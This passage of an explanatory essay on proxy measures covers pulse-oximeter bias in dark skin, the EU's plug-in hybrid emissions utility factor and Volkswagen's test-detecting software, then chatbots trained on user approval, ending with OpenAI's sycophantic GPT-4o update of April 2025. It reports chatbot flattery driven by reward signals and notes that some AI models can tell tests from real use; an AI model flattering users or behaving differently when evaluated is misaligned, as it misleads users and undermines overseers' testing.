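An *R* of 0.72 gives a reading of 92%. During the covid-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service told patients at home to seek medical help at 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. If the oximeter measures a true *R* of 0.72 as 0.68, an error of less than 6%, it displays 93% and the patient does not go to the emergency department. If it measures 0.60, it displays 95% and the patient has no reason to seek help.

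The line varies with the equipment. *Real-Time Subject-Specific Predictive Modeling of PPG Signals for Artifact-Resilient SpO2 Estimation* fitted 103 − 15*R* to its own measurements. Both lines give 92.5% when *R* is 0.7, but when *R* is 1.2, the fitted line gives 85% and the other gives 80%.

### A reading from half a minute ago

Even with the right table, the reading is delayed because blood takes time to travel from the lungs to the fingertip, and longer when the hands are cold or the circulation is weak. The monitor adds further delay by averaging. The one that supplied the reference readings for the 103 − 15*R* line averaged over 10 to 15 seconds.

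Suppose the blood takes 24 seconds to reach the finger and the monitor averages its readings over 12 seconds. During a steady change, averaging adds a delay of half that period, so the total lag is 30 seconds. If a patient stops breathing and the saturation falls by 20 percentage points a minute, the display is 10 points too high. After breathing restarts, the display may keep falling for half a minute while saturation in the blood leaving the lungs is already rising.

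Researchers who calibrate oximeters avoid this problem by holding each volunteer's saturation steady before taking a blood sample, just as Mejdell and Skogestad waited for their distillation column to settle. Researchers who use hospital records can't control saturation this way. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the oximeter reading and the blood sample were typically four minutes apart, and sometimes nine.

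### How skin pigment affects the ratio

In theory, skin colour cancels out of *R*. If dark skin lets through only 40% of the red light, the steady signal falls from 1,000 units to 400 and the dip from 9 to 3.6, so the ratio stays at 0.9%.

The cancellation is exact only if the red light has a single wavelength. Most oximeters use LEDs, which emit a band of wavelengths. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a larger share of longer wavelengths. Haemoglobin that isn't carrying oxygen absorbs these longer wavelengths less. The red signal therefore dips less with each heartbeat, *R* comes out too low, and the oximeter displays too high a saturation. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) links the bias to these broad-band light sources.

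Suppose a red LED emits equal amounts of light at two wavelengths, and a heartbeat dims the shorter by 2% and the longer by 1.5%. The signal dips by 1.75% if the skin passes both wavelengths equally, but by about 1.67% if it passes only half as much of the shorter one. The smaller dip lowers *R* by 5%. The textbook line then gives 92.9% for a patient whose true saturation is 92%, and 81.4% for a patient at 80%, so the error is larger at the lower saturation.

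Experiments support this account. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found in live pigs that pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in saturation. A pilot study in people, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, compared LED oximeters with a prototype that used lasers, which emit almost a single wavelength. As the volunteers' oxygen fell, the LED oximeters read progressively higher in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. Using lasers nearly eliminated this difference, which is good evidence for the mechanism, though the study was small and the prototype is not yet approved for clinical use.

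Pigment is a disturbance in the sense used in the opening section, and the calibration volunteers determine the value that the oximeter assumes for it. If nearly all of them have light skin, the table will be accurate for light skin. Adding more volunteers with dark skin would move the table towards a compromise that reads a little low in one group and a little high in the other. A single table can be accurate for both groups only if the designers make *R* less sensitive to pigment or have the device measure pigment too.

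Calibration groups can be very small. *The Effect of Optical Crosstalk on Accuracy of Reflectance-Type Pulse Oximeter* describes a calibration on ten people, three of them with dark skin. The reference readings came from another pulse oximeter, so any bias in that device would have carried over to the new calibration table.

### How an average error hides a group

Regulators and manufacturers usually summarize an oximeter's accuracy in one figure, called *A*<sub>rms</sub>. They take the difference between each reading and its matching blood sample, square it, average the squares over everyone tested and take the square root. For any group of readings,

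*A*<sub>rms</sub> = √(bias² + scatter²),

where the bias is the average error and the scatter is the standard deviation of the errors around it. US guidance generally looks for an *A*<sub>rms</sub> of about 3 percentage points or less.

Suppose an oximeter's readings have a scatter of 2 points in everyone, with no bias in people with light skin and a bias of +1.5 points in people with dark skin. Its *A*<sub>rms</sub> is 2.0 for people with light skin, 2.5 for people with dark skin, and 2.1 for a sample of eight people with light skin and two with dark skin. The oximeter passes easily, and would pass even if everyone in the sample had dark skin.

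If patients have a true saturation of 90%, staff act on readings of 92% or below, and the errors are normally distributed, staff would miss 16% of the patients with light skin and 40% of those with dark skin. The bias has little effect on *A*<sub>rms</sub>, which depends mostly on the scatter, but it moves a large share of the readings from just below the threshold to just above it.

### What hospital records showed

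In 1990 Jubran and Tobin studied patients on ventilators whose doctors were using an oximeter to decide how much oxygen to give. A reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients, but in Black patients it took a reading of 95% to indicate the same. If an oximeter reads 1.5 percentage points too high and staff adjust the oxygen to hold the reading at 92%, the true saturation stays at 90.5%.

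In 2005 Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus tested three common brands of pulse oximeter on volunteers with low blood oxygen and found that the devices read too high in people with dark skin. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* cites this study as an early warning. The study had little effect on how manufacturers tested their products.

The subject drew wide attention in December 2020, during the pandemic, when Sjoding and colleagues published an analysis of the records of about 10,000 patients at several hospitals. They defined occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen, as an arterial saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, and found it in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, uses these figures to explain how a hospital might send home someone who needs oxygen.

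Later studies of records usually found a gap in the same direction, though often smaller. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 26,603 intensive care patients in which the rates of hidden low oxygen were 6.2% for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In the study of children, the rates were 9.6% and 5.8%. In another study in the review, of 151,070 patients, the average error was only slightly higher for Black patients, at +0.6 points compared with −0.2 for white patients, but the scatter was also wider, at 9.1 points compared with 6.3.

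Such studies have two main weaknesses. First, the delay between the reading and the blood sample adds error, although in the study of children the typical delay was the same for both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. Second, the records contain the patient's race rather than the colour of the skin under the sensor. Race is a rough proxy for skin colour because skin tone varies widely among people of the same race.

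It is less certain how much harm the errors have done. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of the research, found that patients with hidden low oxygen did worse fairly consistently, but that the evidence was insufficient for firm conclusions about racial differences in harm. Very ill patients often have poor circulation, which makes oximeters less accurate, so illness could cause both the false reading and the bad outcome. But the errors probably did some harm, since doctors use the readings to decide whom to admit and whom to treat.

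### Measuring skin tone directly

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which measured skin colour with an instrument and covered five fingertip models that the NHS had supplied to covid patients at home. The researchers recruited 903 patients on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units and deliberately included many with dark skin. Shortly before a routine arterial sample, staff put two of the oximeters on the patient's hand, let the readings settle, recorded them and immediately took the blood. This produced 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings.

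The researchers measured skin tone on the back of the hand as an angle calculated from the skin's lightness and yellowness. The angle is above 55° for very light skin and below −30° for dark skin. At the same true saturation, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

That small shift had a large effect on missed cases. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% across oximeter models for patients with light skin, and from 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with dark skin. Depending on the model, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. Patients with dark skin had fewer false alarms.

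Differences between models matter as much as differences between patients. People with dark skin using the best model for dark skin were less likely to get a falsely reassuring reading than people with light skin using the worst model for light skin. This is partly a trade-off, since a model that reads low in everyone misses fewer cases of low saturation but raises more false alarms. But the oximeters also tended to be worse at separating patients with low saturation from the rest when the patients had dark skin, so a higher alarm threshold for people with dark skin would not completely solve the problem.

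All five oximeter models read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. Dark skin raised the readings across the whole range, which reduced the error in well patients and increased it in ill ones. The root-mean-square error (*A*<sub>rms</sub>) averages over both groups, so it showed no consistent pattern by skin tone.

Martin and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other devices or patients. They tested five cheap models for home use, and hospital oximeters may do better. Critically ill patients often have poor blood flow to the fingers, which can worsen the bias, so the errors may be smaller in people well enough to stay at home. Only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or lower.

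According to Martin and colleagues, two of the largest earlier prospective studies disagreed. One study of 394 intensive care patients found more bias in darker skin, while another of 400 hospital patients found no effect. Both studies judged skin tone subjectively. A 2024 laboratory test found that nine of 11 fingertip oximeters performed worse in the volunteers with the darkest skin.

Because the bias varies with the oximeter model and the saturation, Martin and colleagues could not offer doctors a standard correction. They recommend giving trends more weight than single readings, especially in patients with dark skin. That helps if the error is constant, because subtracting one reading from another cancels it. It helps less if pigment also weakens the oximeter's response to a fall in oxygen, as the pig experiment suggests.

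Doctors judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, partly by counting the events that lower the oximeter reading. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham. In that study, scoring by oxygen level identified roughly 20% fewer of the events defined by airflow in Black participants than in white ones.

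### Revising the test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) last issued final guidance on testing oximeters in 2013. It recommended testing on at least ten healthy volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Martin and colleagues note that the current international standard also requires only ten people and does not mention skin tone.

Two people with dark skin are too few to reveal a bias of the usual size. Suppose people's average errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. In a comparison of two people with dark skin and eight with light skin, chance alone can shift the difference between the groups by about 1.5 points in either direction. With 38 people in each group, that shift is less than half a point.

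The FDA warned in February 2021 that skin pigment, among other things, could affect readings, and then held two expert meetings. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), its draft replacement for the 2013 guidance, recommends testing with at least 150 healthy adults and 3,000 paired measurements, at saturations from 70% to 100%. Staff would compare each volunteer's forehead with the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin tones, and use an instrument to measure skin colour on the forehead and where the sensor sits. At least a quarter of the volunteers should come from each of three bands of the chart. Nobody who took part in calibrating the device should take part in testing it.

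*A*<sub>rms</sub> would still have to be below 3 points, but differences between groups would also be limited. The average errors in any two of the three bands should differ by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%. The same limits would apply to the difference in error across 100° of the skin-tone angle.

Martin and colleagues object that the draft's limit of 1.5 points is at the upper end of the differences they measured, and that differences of this size were associated with many more missed cases. The draft is a little stricter than that limit alone would be, because a manufacturer would have to show with statistical confidence that the difference is under 1.5 points. A device with a true difference of 1.4 points would usually fail. But one with a true difference of 1 point might well pass, and that is enough to matter near a treatment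 threshold.

At least some devices seem able to meet a tighter limit. In July 2026, Philips (2026) announced US clearance for a reusable finger clip with an *A*<sub>rms</sub> of 1.6 points. The company reports that the clip's accuracy differed by less than 0.5 points between the light-skinned and dark-skinned groups it tested, at saturations from 85% to 100%.

The guidance is still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "under construction" and left it off both lists of documents planned for publication that year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since moved it up to a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, so the final version will be published that year if resources permit. Like the draft, the final version will consist of recommendations, and manufacturers may propose other ways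 to meet the legal requirements.

### Cost, skin tone and the oximeters already in use

The new test would be expensive because it needs 15 times the 2013 minimum number of volunteers, and researchers must lower each person's blood oxygen and take about 20 arterial samples. The expense would be hardest on small manufacturers and could delay improved sensors. The draft reduces the burden somewhat by letting companies test similar sensors as a group, and by suggesting that changes that don't affect the light path or the calculation might not need a new clinical study. The example with two volunteers shows why a much smaller test would be inadequate.

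Measuring skin tone is also difficult. Martin and colleagues point out that there is no gold-standard method and that the skin-tone angle depends on where it is measured. The forehead, fingertip and back of the hand can all differ. Matching skin to a chart by eye is cheap, but the result depends on the observer. The FDA's combination of chart and instrument seems reasonable, since a device would have to pass on both.

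Another limitation of testing healthy volunteers is that they have good circulation, unlike many patients. The FDA prefers a laboratory study because it covers a wider range of saturations than hospital patients are likely to provide, and the English study did have only a small share of low values. In the draft, the FDA asks for separate tests of devices sold for use with weak circulation and suggests doing them on a simulator that imitates a weak pulse, but a simulator cannot show how weak circulation and dark skin combine in a real finger.

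The FDA's draft guidance would have the least effect on oximeters that people already own. A manufacturer that can show equal performance across skin tones may apply to change an existing product's label, and the FDA generally intends to review such applications within 30 days. According to MedTech Dive, the agency also plans to list devices with such labels online. But the draft does not cover oximeters sold for "general wellness", which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

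## Plug-in hybrid cars: laboratory tests in place of road emissions

A plug-in hybrid car has a petrol or diesel engine and an electric motor whose battery the owner can charge from a socket. In the European Union, its official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions depend on a laboratory test and on an assumption about how much of its driving will be electric. The assumed share of electric driving has been far too high. Plug-in hybrids first registered in 2024 averaged 24 grams per kilometre in official figures, but about 145 on the road.

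Official emissions figures affect which cars manufacturers build, because the EU uses them to check whether each manufacturer's new cars meet a limit on average emissions. Some governments also base car taxes and subsidies on these figures.

### What a standard cycle gains and loses

The target quantity is the CO2 a car emits per kilometre in ordinary use, which varies with the driver, the route and the weather. If regulators compared two models using a different driver for each, the results might reflect the drivers more than the cars. In the laboratory, both models run on rollers at a controlled temperature and follow the same sequence of speeds, called a cycle. Other laboratories can repeat the test, and regulators have a result before the model goes on sale.

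The disadvantage of laboratory tests is that they cover a narrow range of operating conditions. Manufacturers know the test cycle in advance, so they can favour changes that improve the test result over changes that save fuel on the road. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* that under the old European cycle, known as NEDC, cars from 2001 emitted 4% more on the road than in the test, and cars from 2016 about 37% more. Between 2009, when the EU adopted its first CO2 limits for cars, and 2020, average official emissions fell by 26%, but road emissions fell by only 12%.

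A constant gap would do little harm, because regulators could allow for it when setting limits, much as an engineer corrects the bias of a soft sensor. A growing gap means that part of each year's official improvement is not real. In 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC test cycle with WLTP, which the European Environment Agency says is meant to represent real driving and give comparable results between vehicles. In fuel records that German drivers had posted online, the gap for cars from 2018 was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one.

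### Software that recognized the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test. The software monitored steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On laboratory rollers, for example, a car's wheels turn for a long time while nobody steers. When the signals matched a test, the exhaust controls worked fully. Otherwise the software weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

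Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this, because the software could distinguish a test from ordinary use, as some AI models can, and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. This was an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and published their results in 2014.

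From September 2017, new models in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads, with a portable analyser attached to the exhaust pipe. The route includes town, country and motorway driving, and no two trips are identical, so software cannot easily match a trip to a stored pattern. At first, the EU allowed a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later reduced that allowance. But the road test sets no limit for CO2, so official CO2 figures still come from the laboratory.

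### The utility factor

A manufacturer can test a plug-in hybrid honestly and still get a very misleading figure. The laboratory measures its emissions once while it is using up the battery's charge and once after the charge has run out. Regulators then combine the two results using the utility factor, which is the share of driving they expect the battery to cover. In simplified form,

*E* = *U* × *E*<sub>battery</sub> + (1 − *U*) × *E*<sub>engine</sub>,

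where *E* is the official figure and *U* the utility factor.

Suppose a car emits 150 g/km on its engine and nothing on its battery. If regulators assume that 80% of its driving is electric, the official figure is 0.2 × 150 = 30 g/km. If the real share is 20%, the car emits 0.8 × 150 = 120 g/km. The official figure is then too low by a factor of four, even if both laboratory measurements are perfect.

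Regulators can't know how owners will use a model when they approve it, so they have to assume a value. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2024) explains that they calculate it from the car's electric range, assuming that the driver starts every day with a full battery and that daily distances follow a pattern derived from travel surveys.

For example, a driver travels 60 km on each of four days a week and 160 km on a fifth, 400 km in all. The table shows how much of that distance the battery covers and the resulting emissions if the engine emits 150 g/km.

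| How often the driver charges | 50 km electric range | 80 km electric range |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | 62.5% electric, 56 g/km | 80% electric, 30 g/km |
| Once a week | 12.5% electric, 131 g/km | 20% electric, 120 g/km |
| Never | 0% electric, 150 g/km | 0% electric, 150 g/km |

Regulators calculate the official emissions figure as if every driver charged every night. The larger battery therefore lowers the official figure by 26 g/km, even though it cuts emissions by only 11 g/km for a driver who charges weekly and not at all for one who never plugs in.

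### What the fuel meters showed

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their fuel use and distance travelled. In plug-in hybrids it also records the distance driven in different modes and the energy charged from the grid. Manufacturers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car comes in for service, and since May 2023 national authorities have also had to collect them at roadworthiness inspections.

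These readings are a reference measurement, like the laboratory results plant engineers use, but they come from millions of cars in ordinary use. Burning a litre of petrol releases a known amount of CO2, so emissions can be calculated from fuel use. The first petrol plug-in hybrids with meters used 5.97 litres per 100 km. Multiplying by the Commission's conversion factor of 22.78 gives 136 g/km of CO2. This calculation needs only total fuel and total distance, not an estimate of the electric share.

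The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, studied readings from about 920,000 plug-in hybrids. According to Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*, average official emissions fell from 37 g/km for 2021 cars to 29 g/km for 2023 cars, while road emissions rose from about 130 to 134 g/km. Regulators had assumed an electric share of driving of around 80%, but the real share was close to 20%.

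*Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by Transport & Environment (T&E), a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, compares test and road emissions for 2024. In European Environment Agency data from 220,000 plug-in hybrids, emissions averaged 24 g/km in the official test and 145 g/km on the road.

Petrol and diesel cars also emit more on the road than in the test, but the gap is far smaller. Díaz and Dornoff of the ICCT, in a report with Tietge, put the gap at 18% for cars from 2021 and 19% for cars from 2023. The Commission had expected about 16%, since a laboratory cannot reproduce everything that happens on a road.

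Plug-in hybrids emit less than ordinary cars on the road, but the difference is much smaller than in the official figures. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) covers the first meter data, in which plug-in hybrids' official emissions were 73% lower than those of petrol and diesel cars, but their road emissions were only 23% lower. For cars from 2024, T&E found that road emissions were 14% lower. Comparing plug-in hybrids with the average petrol or diesel car is a little unfair to them, because they are larger. In the Commission's sample they weighed about 2,020 kilograms on average, compared with 1,550 for petrol and diesel cars, so some of their buyers would otherwise have bought a car with above-average emissions.

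### Why the published figures differ

The ICCT study of 920,000 cars found that road emissions for 2023 were 4.6 times the official value, while Díaz and colleagues report that they were 401% higher, or about five times the official value. The figures probably differ because Díaz and colleagues calculate the gap for each car and then average the gaps, which gives more influence to cars with very low official values. Suppose two cars both emit 120 g/km on the road, and their official values are 20 and 60. Their individual gaps are 500% and 100%, an average of 300%, but 120 is only 200% more than their average official value of 40.

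The same effect may explain a discrepancy in *Can Plug-in Hybrids Deliver the Promised CO2 Reductions?* (2026), a preprint based on 457,303 vehicles. It reports a gap of about 300%, although its road average of 138 g/km is only 200% above its test average of 46 g/km. That test average is also well above those in other studies, probably because the sample has a different mix of models.

Sampling matters even more for recent cars. The earliest readings come mostly from cars that transmit data wirelessly, and these tend to be heavier. In the Commission's first sample, 39% of the plug-in hybrids were from Mercedes-Benz. That sample gave road emissions of 139 g/km for cars from 2021. The ICCT later found about 130 g/km for that year's cars, using a sample that probably covered about half of that year's plug-in hybrids.

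The figure of 145 for 2024 is also an early reading, so it may fall as more data arrive. A fairer comparison uses the earliest readings for each year. These give 139 g/km on the road for cars from 2021, 138 for 2023 and 145 for 2024, while the official values fell from 40 to 28 to 24. Road emissions were therefore flat until 2023 and then rose by 5%. The rise is uncertain, but neither comparison shows the large improvement in the official values occurring on the road.

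All these analyses use the same meters, so they could agree even if the meters were faulty. Better confirmation comes from older studies that used drivers' own fuel records, company car data and surveys. ICCT's *Real-world usage of plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2022) found that private plug-in hybrids used 2.5 to 3.5 times as much fuel as in the official test, and company cars 4 to 5 times as much. A 2020 white paper by ICCT and Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, found that the real electric share was about half the assumed one.

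The meters are less reliable for the electric share than for total fuel use. *Coming back to reality* (Dornoff and Zacharof, 2022) points out that an inspector can check the readings for each mode only if the car reports which mode it is in and how much energy is flowing through the battery. The Commission had to exclude 3,049 Volkswagen plug-in hybrids from its calculation of the electric share because they had not correctly reported the energy charged from the grid.

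The electric share also needs a definition, because the engine often runs while the battery is supplying power. The Commission calculated it in three ways for 115,587 cars. Counting every kilometre on which the car was using up its battery charge gave 42%. Counting only the kilometres with the engine off gave 31%. Comparing the useful energy from the grid with the useful energy from fuel gave 28%, and this version matched the gap in CO2 emissions most closely. Weighting each car by the distance it travelled lowered all three shares, so cars with high mileage did a smaller share of their driving on electricity.

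Plug-in hybrids also produce emissions in electric mode, contrary to the assumption that battery driving emits nothing, because the engine starts at high speed or when the driver needs more power. T&E found that they emitted 68 g/km on average in this mode, according to Vaielettrico's *Transport & Environment*. With a 42% share of battery driving, the example car, which emits 150 g/km on its engine, would average 87 g/km if battery driving were clean. At 68 g/km in electric mode, it averages about 116 g/km.

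### Longer range without more electric driving

The average electric range of new plug-in hybrids rose from 58 km in 2021 to 75 km in 2024, according to a T&E analysis in Dnews' *Oι εκπομπές ρύπων των plug-in σε πραγματικές συνθήκες είναι σχεδόν έξι φορές*. Regulators assume that cars with a longer range drive a larger share of their distance on electricity, so official emissions fell automatically. In the data the ICCT studied, the real share fell as range increased.

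One reason is that a larger battery helps only people who charge it. Another is that the new models were heavier and more powerful, so they burned more fuel whenever the engine ran. Suppose the extra weight raises a car's engine emissions from 150 to 160 g/km, while its electric range rises enough to lift the assumed share of electric driving from 80% to 85%. The official figure falls from 30 to 24 g/km. If the owner still drives only 20% of the distance on electricity, road emissions rise from 120 to 128 g/km.

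The data do not show that a bigger battery makes people charge less. Cars with different ranges attract different buyers, and a long-range model might appeal to people who drive long distances. Company cars, which make up around 60% of new registrations in Europe, probably have a large effect on how often people charge, since many employers pay for fuel and their drivers save nothing by plugging in.

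Differences between countries suggest that charging habits can change. Among countries with more than 500 petrol plug-in hybrids in the Commission's first sample, road emissions exceeded official ones by 287% in Poland and by a smaller but still large 176% in Finland. The Commission suggests that the difference may reflect how well each country promotes charging.

Carmakers have blamed drivers for the gap between test and road emissions, according to CleanTechnica's *EU to End Undercounting of Plug-in Hybrid Emissions* (2022), a republished T&E article. T&E, a campaign group, instead blamed small batteries, weak electric motors, large engines and the lack of fast charging. Both explanations are probably partly right, but regulators can correct the official figure without settling the argument because the fuel meters record the combined effect.

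### Why the factor matters to carmakers

Suppose a manufacturer must keep its average emissions at or below 90 g/km. It sells equal numbers of ordinary cars at 150 g/km and plug-in hybrids with an official value of 30, so it just meets the limit. If regulators lower the assumed share of electric driving from 80% to 50%, the plug-in hybrids count as 75 g/km and the average rises to 112.5. To get back to 90, the manufacturer could replace 15 ordinary cars out of every 100 cars it sells with fully electric ones.

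The generous assumption has a large effect in real fleets. For 2021 to 2023, Díaz and colleagues put the average gap at about 16% for Volvo without its plug-in hybrids and 163% with them. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average for all new cars in Europe fell by 28%, but road emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding fully electric cars, the reductions were 16% and 1%. Nearly all of the real reduction therefore came from electric cars, and almost none of the official improvement in cars with engines occurred on the road.

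The ICCT also estimates that the official figures omit 20 million tonnes of CO2 for each year's new plug-in hybrids in Europe, spread over the cars' lifetimes, newmobility.news reports. This is the average gap of 99 g/km multiplied by the about 840,000 plug-in hybrids registered each year and the 240,000 km that the ICCT assumes each will travel.

### Revising the factor

In July 2022 the EU agreed to lower the utility factor in two steps, from 2025 and from 2027, and to review the second step in 2024 using the meter data. The official formula divides a car's battery range by a fixed distance and uses a curve to convert the result into an assumed electric share. Regulators changed only the fixed distance, raising it from 800 km to 2,200 km in the first step and to a planned 4,260 km in the second. For a battery range of 70 km, the assumed share falls from about 84% to 54%, then 34%. With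 that range, a car that emits 150 g/km on its engine would have an official value of 24 g/km under the original factor, 69 under the first revision and 99 under the second.

Even after the second step, T&E expects road emissions to be 18% above the official values. That is about the same as the gap for petrol and diesel cars, so the 2027 factor would treat all cars with engines roughly equally. Peter Mock, who heads the ICCT in Europe, says the first step alone does not go far enough.

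Carmakers have lobbied to cancel the second step because they plan models years ahead and a lower factor makes plug-in hybrids less useful for meeting the 2030 targets. ecomento's *Neue Emissionsberechnung für Plug-in-Hybride soll erst 2030 kommen* (2026) quotes Hildegard Müller, president of the German carmakers' association VDA, who argues that a delay gives manufacturers and suppliers prospects for the future and keeps plug-in hybrids attractive to buyers. Carmakers also say their cars have improved since 2023. Dnews reports that electric range rose from 63 to 117 km in models updated for 2026.

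Their best argument is that the meter data may not apply to cars with a range of 117 km, because most of the data come from cars with much shorter ranges. Drivers who need to charge only twice a week might do so more reliably than those who have to charge every night. But regulators made a similar prediction about the earlier increase in range, and it was wrong. T&E also notes that road emissions rose in the newest data, when carmakers were already claiming improvements. If longer-range cars do perform better, the meter data will show it, and regulators can raise the factor.

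When an earlier ICCT study reported a growing gap for ordinary cars, the European carmakers' association ACEA replied that the meters had not been running long enough to show trends, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. This objection now has little force for plug-in hybrids, because the latest European dataset covers 9.9 million vehicles and four years of registrations. Oeko-Institut's *New study by Fraunhofer ISI, Öko-Institut and ifeu* (2026) reports that the three German institutes analysed about a million vehicles and warned against weakening the planned changes.

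On 28 November 2026, a day before the second step was due to take effect, the European Commission proposed postponing it until 1 January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, which would keep the 2025 factor. Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* quotes the Commission as offering "temporary short-term flexibility" so that manufacturers can invest in cars with longer ranges. The delay would apply retroactively from 29 November, but the European Parliament and the member states can still object. Müller welcomed the delay but wanted it to last beyond 2029, while T&E wants the EU to keep the correction.

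The United States has made a similar concession. Green Car Reports' *PHEVs pollute more than billed, but EPA just gave them a pass* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency delayed its correction from the 2027 model year to 2031, also to give manufacturers stability and time.

The 80 km threshold would create a large jump in the official figures. Take two cars that each emit 150 g/km when running on their engines. One with a battery range of 79 km would have an official value of about 94 g/km under the stricter factor, while one with a range of 80 km would have a value of about 62 g/km under the 2025 factor. One extra kilometre of range would cut official emissions by a third but barely change road emissions. Manufacturers would have a strong reason to build cars with ranges just above the threshold, whether or not owners charge them.

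The Commission intends to update the factor regularly from road data starting in 2030, according to *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* (Potter, 2026). Díaz and colleagues also recommend regular updates, along with a mechanism that would lower a manufacturer's future CO2 target if its gap grows. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, suggests that the EU could base its rules directly on meter data instead of test cycles. The meters would then need much stricter checks, because manufacturers would benefit from readings that are too low.

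Regular updates also depend on getting the readings sooner. Readings collected in 2024 became public only in 2026, and the data include few recent cars because many have not yet come in for service. New models approved from 29 November 2026 must send their readings to the manufacturer wirelessly, which should shorten the delay and add data from cars that dealers rarely see.

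## Chatbots trained on user approval

Regulators can check a car's official emissions against its fuel meter, but developers of AI chatbots have no comparable way to check whether an answer helped the user. If someone asks a chatbot whether to confront a sister about an unpaid loan, the value of the advice depends on what happens in the family over the next few months. The company never sees that, but it does see whether the user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The user's approval is therefore the proxy for the target quantity, which is the benefit to the user.

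User approval is easy to collect, arrives within seconds and covers every subject people ask about. It is a fair guide to many kinds of quality, since users can tell when a program doesn't run or an answer misses the question. It is less reliable when users can't check the answer or when the best answer is unwelcome.

### From ratings to a reward model

Training a chatbot takes far more ratings than people can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited number, often by showing someone two answers and asking which is better, and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts people's preferences. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

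chance = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. This calibrates the scores only for the kind of answer that people rated.

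OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If flattering answers score slightly higher on average, they gradually become more common, even if nobody asks for them.

When a chatbot is trained on user approval, the reward model may predict approval badly, and approval may be a poor guide to what benefits users. More ratings can improve the reward model. But if users approve of answers that harm them, a more accurate reward model will make the chatbot give those answers more reliably.

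### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with users, praises them or takes their side more than the facts justify. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode.

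The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of customer feedback, recent data and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its second account, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

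A small change in the weight given to each signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the predicted ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer does, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training then pushes the chatbot towards flattery in similar cases.

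Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

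The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch. They said this model's behaviour felt slightly off.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, blames lapses in quality control, since testers had instructions to check tone and style but none about sycophancy. But OpenAI also faced a hard choice between vague misgivings and good figures. It went with the figures and launched, a decision it later called wrong.

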